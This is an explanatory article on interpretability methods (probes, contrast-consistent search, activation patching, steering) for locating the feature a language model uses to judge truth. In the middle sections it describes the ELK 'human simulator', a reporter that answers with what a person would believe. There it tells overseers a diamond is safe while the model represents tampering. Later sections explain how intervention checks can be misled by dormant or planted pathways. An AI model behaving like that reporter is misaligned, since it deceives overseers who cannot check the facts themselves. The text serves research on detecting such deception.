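# Causal intervention tests for identifying the truth feature a language model uses

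## Candidate truth features and the reason for intervening on them

In a causal intervention test, researchers change the activity inside a neural network at a chosen point and measure the effect on its output. When a language model processes a sentence, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, and several patterns in these activations differ between true and false sentences. Some of the patterns may track truth, within the limits of what the model has learned. Others may track what people tend to believe or how a sentence is worded. To identify which pattern the model uses, researchers change each one in turn and see which change alters what the model does.

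The choice matters because a model's statements can depart from the truth in predictable ways. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that one rewarded for text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A reliable internal signal of truth would let people check a model's statements even where they cannot check the facts. A signal of human belief would fail in those cases, even though it would look just as reliable on statements people can check.

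### Directions and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

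h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, the vector has 4,096 entries.

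For a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France.", researchers usually read the residual stream at the final period, because attention has had access to all the preceding words by then. Each reading is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in this space, and projecting a point onto it yields one number. If true sentences mostly score high and false ones low, the direction separates them. It is then a candidate direction, meaning that it might be the model's truth feature, an internal variable that tracks whether a statement is true as far as the model can tell.

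The search for a single truth direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Under this hypothesis, the projection of an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behavior accordingly. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings and list counterexamples, so a model might represent truth in a form that no single direction captures.

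The simplest way to find a candidate is to train a probe, a small classifier, on statements with known labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation, μ the average activation over the training statements, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels, and w is then the candidate direction. An even simpler recipe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, which gives the difference-in-means direction. Whatever a probe can recover from activations is decodable.

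Probes of this kind can reach almost perfect accuracy, but the same training method can produce several candidate directions in one model, so accuracy does little to show which one the model uses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences about cities separated true from false nearly perfectly from layer 4 onward. They then applied it to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Between layers 4 and 10, the probe almost always scored true negations as false and false ones as true, because the activations there mostly carried a signal that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7 this signal explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variation, compared with about 0.1 for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. The two were level at layer 12, and the more general direction was dominant by the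 middle layers. For arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", a usable direction appeared only much later in the network, and telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction again.

More varied training data can rule out candidate features that track a statement's wording rather than its truth. It cannot rule out a feature that tracks what an informed person would believe, because people supply the labels, and every labeled statement is therefore one whose truth value somebody knows. On those statements, what is true matches what an informed person would believe, so a probe with a perfect score may have found either feature.

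### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth feature without using labels. They reasoned that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and that few other features share this logical structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which the model's activations have that structure.

It starts from yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, for instance "Is Paris in France? Yes" (call it x⁺) and "Is Paris in France? No" (x⁻). The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is the less interesting difference. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same separately for the "No" texts. A probe then maps each adjusted activation to a probability p. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged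 over all the pairs:

consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The probabilities nearly add up to one, so the consistency penalty is only 0.01, and the confidence penalty is 0.04. The confidence penalty is needed because a probe that assigned 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent. For that probe, the confidence penalty is 0.25. After training, the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) gives the answer to the question. The penalties don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

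Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' direct answers, corrected for any bias toward one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Another experiment placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. For UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This may mean that the CCS direction represents what the model has inferred, even when the model outputs a false answer. The evidence for this is weaker because, as Burns and colleagues noted, a series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The direct answers may have become less accurate because of the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers in the examples.

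### Why more than one candidate survives

Many features share the structure of truth, contrary to the premise that few do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS penalties perfectly. Such a property h equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, for example 1 for questions with an even number of letters. If the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, the two outputs always add up to one, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence penalty is zero too. The theorem does not establish whether a linear probe can express such a property in a real model, or whether training would find it.

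Their experiments showed that this does happen. They took film reviews, formed contrast pairs about whether each review was positive, and randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, produced probes that instead sorted the prompts perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again assigned at random. The probes classified the prompts by Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

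The evidence about Alice is ambiguous because, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, the probe might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer. A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating her view of the text in question. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's likely answer for texts about companies and the correct answer for the rest. Simpler clustering methods mostly gave the correct topic. A probe can therefore detect an opinion that the model has to infer instead of the truth, though this depends on the method.

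Farquhar and colleagues then made a more general argument, which is the main reason for looking beyond consistency. Text on the internet comes from people with different beliefs, and a model predicts it better if it represents what the writer believes. So a capable model probably contains features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous individuals. Any reasonably coherent agent among them rejects the negation of a statement it accepts and accepts the conjunction of two statements it accepts, so its beliefs satisfy the same conditions as the model's own knowledge. Stricter consistency conditions would eliminate the banana/shed feature, but not the features for coherent agents' beliefs.

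One reply, from Burns, is that such features will be few, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because language models can represent a great many features and the beliefs of many different agents would be useful for prediction. How many there are is an empirical question that neither paper answers. Even with only two candidates, researchers would need a criterion other than consistency to choose between them, since both would already satisfy it.

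### The direct translator and the human simulator

The most troublesome alternative to a truth feature is one that tracks what a well-informed human would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defenses. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecasts look good. A forecast can look good because the diamond is safe, but also because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast the misleading image correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though nothing in the image reveals it.

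The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an additional output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter trains only on cases people understand, because people can't supply the right answers for the others. Two very different reporters would answer all of these training cases correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while the human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. When a theft is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labels contain human mistakes, training even favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

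Christiano and colleagues considered improving the labels by having a person carry out the tampering and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. This catches a reporter that imitates a naive observer, but not one that imitates a very careful observer who draws the best conclusions that human concepts allow. They therefore also examined changes to the training itself, including a penalty on reporters that depend on variables late in the predictor's computation.

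The same ambiguity affects directions in a language model. A human-simulation feature is an internal variable that tracks what a human, or an informed human, would believe about a statement. A language model can acquire one without a separate reporter, because such a variable helps it predict human writing. In the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, the informed human is one of many simulated agents. It is the hardest to exclude because its beliefs are coherent and match the labels.

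### Decodable information and used information

If the candidates agree on every case that people can check, their accuracy can't distinguish them, but their role in the model might. Intervention tests are therefore based on the proposal that the truth feature is the candidate the model uses. Similarly, some philosophical accounts count an internal state as a belief only if it guides what the system does.

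A probe cannot show that a model uses a feature, because it only reads the activations. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example in small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance within the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the parts of the residual stream that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas cutting the attention link that supplied the next bracket to close made performance collapse. The two interventions were of different kinds, so their effects are not fully comparable, but the negligible effect of deleting depth and distance is itself evidence that probes can recover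 information a model barely uses.

Larger models also show the gap, though to varying degrees. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies relations between a category and its members. It reports that directions in Qwen3 14B often decoded the relation reasonably well but only weakly controlled the model's choice of words. In two Llama models, the scores for both decoding and control were relatively high. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behavior.

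To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene, and three techniques do most of the work:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the dose.
- Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction, so that later layers can no longer read it there.
- Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, such as a true and a false statement, and copies an activation from one run into the other.

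If an intervention changes the model's output in the expected way, later computation used what the intervention altered. In most experiments, that output is the model's answer when asked whether a statement is true. This is a problem for the proposal because a model trained on human writing, and then on human ratings, may base its answers on a feature representing what people would accept. Changing that feature would then change the answers most, even if the model also contained a truth feature. The test may therefore favor whichever feature drives the answers, whether or not it represents truth.

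## Replacing activations to find where a judgment of truth is formed

A language model keeps a separate residual-stream vector for every token at every layer, so it might represent the truth of a sentence in any of thousands of places. Before comparing candidate directions, researchers need to know which of these places affect the answer. Activation patching finds them by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of such methods to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, which scored parts of a network by their causal effect on its output. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

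### Chicago and Toronto

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied the method to Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt began with two labeled examples, a true sentence about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi. It ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model had to complete with TRUE or FALSE. A second prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the last statement true. The experiment then went as follows:

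1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the residual-stream vector at every token position and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one position and one layer replace the vector with the stored one. Everything downstream then computes from the replacement.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.
4. Repeat for every other position and layer.

The recorded number is negative when the model gives FALSE a higher probability than TRUE, and positive when it gives TRUE the higher probability. Suppose the model normally gives TRUE a probability of 0.05 and FALSE 0.90 on the Chicago prompt, so the number is about −2.9. If a swap changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the number rises to about 0.7. The change, here about 3.6, is the indirect effect of the activation at that place.

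The two prompts differ only in the city, so a swap can have an effect only if it carries over something that depends on the city. Swaps at words before the city have no effect, because the model computes each position from the text up to that point, which is identical in both prompts.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps with large effects fell into three groups:

- Group (a) probably represents the city itself. Replacing it amounts to telling the model that the sentence is about Toronto.
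- Group (b) lies over the last word of the statement and the period after it.
- Group (c) already holds the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to these vectors, the top-scoring words were "true", "True" and "TRUE".

Group (b) is the most promising place to look for a truth feature, because the model has processed the whole statement and the vectors don't yet simply encode the word it will output. Marks and Tegmark therefore hypothesized that group (b) stores whether the statement is true, and they later steered the model there. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) gives some independent evidence that periods collect information about sentences. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, swapping the whole first sentence of a prompt stopped working at about the layer where swapping only its period worked best. This suggests that information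 from the sentence moves to the period in the early layers.

Marks and Tegmark found this pattern in the 7B and 13B models for both kinds of statement they tested, which were about cities and Spanish–English translations. But in the 70B model they found it only for the statements about cities. So researchers can't assume that the period is the right place to look in a new model, or even for a new topic in the same model.

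### What a full swap leaves open

A full swap replaces the entire vector, so it changes everything in it that differs between the two runs. At the period, those differences may include whether the statement is true, which city it mentions, how closely the city is associated with Canada, whether an informed person would believe the statement, and how probable the text is. If the answer flips to TRUE, any of these could be responsible. For plain sentences about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence.

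In geometric terms, if x is the vector in the Chicago run and x′ is the vector in the Toronto run, the full swap adds x′ − x, which has a nonzero component along almost every direction in the space. The swap therefore changes the vector's components along all the candidate directions at once, and the result is the same whichever direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark noted that their simple, uncontroversial statements could not separate truth from "commonly believed".

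Swaps at single places can also mislead about location. A model might hold the same information in two places, either of which is enough to maintain the answer, so that swapping just one leaves the output unchanged. According to *PatchLens* (2026), an unchanged output means that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an effect measured at one place while the rest of the model runs normally may differ once another place has changed. Single swaps generally cannot test for this, so both places have to be changed together. When the three tested one well-studied pair of components in GPT-2 small this way, changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run.

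### Swapping along one direction

To test one candidate, researchers replace only the part of the vector that lies along it. Let u be the candidate direction, scaled to length 1. The patched vector is

x + ((x′ − x)·u)u

The dot product x·u is the value of x along u. The formula removes this value, inserts x′·u, and leaves every perpendicular component as it was. Take u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with

x = (2, 1, 3) and x′ = (1, 8, 9)

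The value along u is 2 in x and 7 in x′, so the formula adds 5u = (3, 4, 0) to x. The result is (5, 5, 3), whose value along u is 7. Its third entry is still 3, as in x, while the third entry of x′ is 9. Its first entry is 5, which matches neither the 2 in x nor the 1 in x′. Swapping the value along one direction can therefore produce a vector unlike either original.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used this formula to study multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe on the activation at the end of each option to detect whether the model would pick that option. They then exchanged the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, and swapped activations between the original and altered prompts. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer's score. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, swapping between options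 with the same letter scored 0.94 for the full vector and 0.87 along the probe's direction alone, so one direction out of thousands accounted for almost the whole effect.

When Wong and colleagues matched the options by content instead, the full swap scored 1.02 and the single-direction swap scored −0.01. They concluded that the direction is tied to the letter. But a feature that tracked only correctness would give the same result. An option with the same content is right in both prompts or wrong in both, so its value along such a direction would barely differ between them, and swapping it would change little.

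Their other experiment shows why it still matters where the swap is made. A probe could tell which option had won as soon as the model had processed the last option, but swapping the probed part of the activation at that point had a negligible effect. The swap was effective only at the last token before the answer.

### A swap that works through an inactive pathway

Swapping activations along a direction can change the answer as expected even when the model does not use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called the false impression that the model uses the direction an interpretability illusion.

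Suppose that one component of a model produces two numbers, (a, b), and that later layers read only b. The model answers TRUE if the score 2b + s is positive, where s comes from the rest of the model and is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. On ordinary inputs, a equals s and b is always 0, so the component contributes nothing to the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of a causally disconnected, because a has no effect on the score, and the direction of b dormant, because b could affect the score but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs.

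Now patch from a true statement, with activation (1, 0), into a false one, with activation (−1, 0), while s stays at −1:

| What is swapped | Patched activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Along a, u = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Along b, u = (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Along the diagonal, u = (1/√2, 1/√2) | (0, 1) | +1 |

The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), which has a value of √2 along the diagonal. The formula therefore adds √2·u = (1, 1), and b becomes 1 for the first time. The score rises to +1, the same as for a true statement. The diagonal direction also separates true from false statements, because it contains a. It would pass a probe test and a patching test, even though the model's ordinary answers don't depend on this component.

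Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model represents which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues still searched for a direction inside that MLP, and for another in the residual stream just after the layer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for its effect on the output.

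An MLP expands its input to a longer hidden vector, here with 3,072 entries, and a weight matrix then compresses this to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector therefore have no effect on later computation. Researchers can split the trained direction into a part the matrix passes on and a part it discards, then swap activations along each separately. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues split the direction according to what three attention heads important for the task can read.

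| What is swapped | Share of the score gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The gap is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A value of 100 percent means that the swap closes the gap on average, and a higher value means that the swap reverses the gap. Swapping along the direction in the MLP closed almost half the gap, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly widened it. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect later layers also eliminated most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

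The illusion also appeared when the researchers made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They expect it to be common, because it requires only an MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, they even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the direction reflects something the MLP has learned.

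### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these directions reflect real facts about how a network represents information. Activations on real inputs naturally vary along dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a large part of a valid direction may have no effect on that layer.

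Wu and colleagues argued this with the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, which is the example above with s added as a third entry of the activation. The output is then 0·a + 2b + 1·s. The obvious genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculated that swapping along this part keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the genuine direction would fail the test.

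The 20 percent figure holds only if the readable part stays at its reduced length. When rescaled to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the readable part keeps the whole effect. The test still fails in the toy network, because the illusory diagonal has the same readable part apart from its length. That part also keeps the whole effect when rescaled, and 40 percent when not. Neither version of the calculation identifies the diagonal as illusory, though the test worked perfectly when a and b formed a component of their own and s lay outside it. The result therefore depends on where one draws the boundaries between components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this, and defended the usual boundaries by arguing that attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

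Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The MLP direction flipped only about 4 percent of the answers in a model that gets more than 90 percent right, which they took as a failure to find anything. The score gap can also exaggerate an effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the gap without changing the model's behavior. In the Eiffel Tower experiments, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

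The last objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. They also defended the score gap as a measure because several components often contribute to one answer, and three with an effect of this size would reliably flip it. There is little disagreement about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and flipped about 4 percent of answers by intervening in the MLP and 70 percent by intervening in the residual stream. The dispute is over whether the MLP direction counts as part of the model's mechanism. Identifying a truth feature requires finding what produces the model's answers to ordinary statements, and a direction that works only when separated from the rest of its activation is poor evidence about that, whether or not it is called part of the mechanism.

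### Checks on a successful swap

The easiest check is to compare a swap along the candidate direction with a full swap at the same place. If only the single-direction swap works, a likely explanation is that it activated an otherwise inactive pathway. A component could also contain two active signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be common.

They also recommended searching in the residual stream rather than inside MLPs. Everything the model adds at a token position passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass the swap at that position. They ran their experiment at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The argument is weaker for a truth direction at the period that ends a statement, because attention at the end of the prompt can still draw information directly from the city's name and the other words.

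Another check is whether the swap affects later layers through pathways the model normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations outside a model's normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but not if it activates a normally silent pathway. In a small network constructed for the paper, adding the difference-in-means vector moves both examples of one class into the other, but one of them moves only through a unit that no ordinary input activates.

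Rejecting swaps that produce unusual activations can miss those that succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how unusual the patched activation was did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Those successes tended to have more typical activations than genuine ones.

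Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while restricting later MLP neurons to their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check scored 0.82 or more, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

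In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The risk was higher in one case, when Liu and Chen trained directions for their effect but barred the training from using the most prominent directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30 percent of the resulting successes on a grammar task showed signs of a hidden pathway. The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the same measure detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range. Liu and Chen's tasks concerned grammar, pronouns and names, so it is still unknown how often swaps along truth directions work through such pathways.

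## Adding a truth direction in the Geometry of Truth experiments

Patching suggested that LLaMA-2-13B stores its judgment of whether a statement is true in the activations around the final period, but swapping those activations whole could not show which direction carries the judgment. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested individual directions by adding each one to the residual stream and measuring the effect on the model's answers. The directions came from three training methods and classified statements about equally well, but their effects in the 13B model differed greatly. Difference in means, the simplest method, had the largest effects.

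### Training text, test statements and dose

Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to five sets of text:

- statements about cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine."
- the same statements together with negated versions, which contain "not"
- number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four."
- the same comparisons together with others that use "smaller"
- "likely" text, which consists of 10,000 nonfactual passages from an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely

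For its statements about cities, *The Geometry of Truth* chose false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. The likely text is a comparison. It makes no factual claims, so a direction fitted to it should track how probable a text is, regardless of whether the text is true.

They then applied three methods to the activations at the final period: difference in means, contrast-consistent search and logistic regression, the usual way to train a labeled probe. Contrast-consistent search needs pairs of opposites, so they used it only on the two sets that contain such pairs.

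The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic absent from all the training sets. Each prompt began with two labeled examples, a false one that translated "fruta" as "goat" and a true one that translated "carne" as "meat". Then came a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added the direction if the new statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. A direction that captured only something about cities or numbers should have little effect on how the model labels statements about Spanish words.

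Too small a dose can make a useful direction look useless, so they needed a rule for setting it. They scaled each vector θ so that

p(μ_F + θ) = p(μ_T)

where p is the probe's output, and μ_F and μ_T are the average activations of the false and true training statements. According to the probe, adding θ therefore turns the average false statement into the average true one.

This rule puts the methods on a common scale, but the total added was larger than the one average difference between false and true that it suggests. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added the vector at two token positions in each of layers 8 to 14. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so by layer 14 each of the two positions has received the vector seven times.

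### The normalized indirect effect

For each group of statements, Marks and Tegmark averaged P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), which they called the probability difference, PD. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that steering reproduces. For false statements it is

NIE = (PD*_F − PD_F) / (PD_T − PD_F)

where the asterisk marks the steered runs. Exchanging F and T gives the formula for true statements.

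Suppose the model gives true statements an average probability of 0.80 for TRUE and 0.10 for FALSE, so PD_T is 0.70. For false statements the averages are 0.15 and 0.75, so PD_F is −0.60 and the gap is 1.30. If steering changes the averages for false statements to 0.55 and 0.35, PD*_F is 0.20. This is an increase of 0.80 from PD_F, so the NIE is 0.80/1.30, or about 0.62.

An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect on average, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The value can exceed 1, or be negative if steering shifts the model toward FALSE. The NIE isn't the share of answers that flip. With these invented numbers, the average probability difference changes sign at an NIE of 0.46, but the answers for individual statements could flip earlier or later.

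### Why logistic regression and difference in means disagree

The direction that best separates two classes is not always the direction along which they differ. Marks and Tegmark explained this by considering a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

For example, suppose activations have two entries. Truth contributes t·(1, 0), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another feature, perhaps the size of the city, contributes f·(1, 1), where f ranges from −2 to 2 for true and false statements alike. The activation is the sum of the two, (t + f, f).

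Averaging over many statements cancels f, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But it is a poor classifier because the first entry also contains f, so a false statement with f = 2 scores higher than a true one with f = −1. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives t exactly, so the direction (1, −1) classifies every statement correctly. Logistic regression finds this direction because, on data that a straight line can separate, it converges to the line with the widest margin. This direction is 45 degrees away from the truth direction because it has to cancel f.

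The scaling rule makes the two steering vectors (2, 0) and (1, −1). Their effects depend on how later layers combine the entries:

| What later layers use | Change from adding (2, 0) | Change from adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First entry minus second | 2 | 2 |
| First entry only | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of both entries | 2 | 0 |

In all three cases, the normal gap between true and false statements is 2 on average. Adding the difference in means reproduces that gap whichever combination the model uses, and this holds generally as long as later layers respond in proportion to what researchers add. The logistic regression vector is guaranteed to reproduce the gap only if the model combines the entries in the same way as the probe. It is also shorter, at about 1.4 instead of 2. It can never be longer than the difference in means, because the scaling rule makes it equal to the projection of the difference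 in means onto the probe's direction.

Difference in means therefore has a built-in advantage in steering, which comes from including every feature that differs on average between the true and false training statements. A high NIE shows that something in this mixture affects the answers, but that something may not be truth.

Difference in means can also classify well after a correction for how activations vary within each class. Marks and Tegmark made this correction by multiplying the difference-in-means vector by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. They proved that when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. They used the uncorrected vector for steering.

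### What steering did to the Spanish statements

These are the NIEs for the Spanish statements, where "false" means adding the vector to false statements and "true" means subtracting it from true ones.

| Training text | Method | 13B, false | 13B, true | 70B, false | 70B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
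| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Larger | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger | Difference in means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
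| Larger and smaller | Difference in means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller | Contrast-consistent search | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

When trained on cities, logistic regression scored .13 on false statements in the 13B model, while difference in means scored .77. With the invented gap above, a score of .13 would leave the average probability difference at −0.43, so the model would still clearly favor FALSE, while a score of .77 would raise the difference to 0.40. When the training data also included negations, contrast-consistent search scored .31 and difference in means scored .85.

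Accuracy on the Spanish statements was very similar across methods, so it was almost no help in predicting how strongly a direction would steer the model. All the probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labeled more than 95 percent of the statements correctly, but in the 13B model the logistic regression direction from that set scored only .07 for steering.

The evidence is much weaker for the 70B model. On true statements, every direction trained on factual statements scored at least .89, and logistic regression did slightly better than difference in means for both sets of statements about cities. On false statements, the two methods' directions trained on cities differed only slightly, with scores of .55 and .58. The intervention may also have been in the wrong place, because patching had not shown that the 70B model collects information about Spanish translations at the period.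 That might explain the weaker effects on false statements, but not the nearly complete effects on true ones.

Adding negated statements to the training statements about cities increased the effect for both methods that use labels. Marks and Tegmark had expected this to help, because a feature such as "close association" (Beijing is closely associated with China) correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement reduces that feature's influence.

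Adding "smaller" to the number comparisons had the opposite effect in the 13B model, where the score for difference in means fell from .71 to .26 even though the probes became more accurate. Marks and Tegmark did not explain the drop. In their plots for the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", so averaging over both may have cancelled much of the difference and left a weak steering vector. In the 70B model, the two sets separate along a common direction, and the score barely changed (.67 and .66).

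### The direction fitted to likely text

The direction from likely text is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that steering identifies truth. The training text contained nothing true or false, yet the difference-in-means direction from it scored .70 on false statements in the 13B model. That is higher than the score of any logistic regression or contrast-consistent search direction in the same test, and much higher than the .26 for the difference-in-means direction from both kinds of number comparison. The likely-text probe classified truth poorly overall, and it did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

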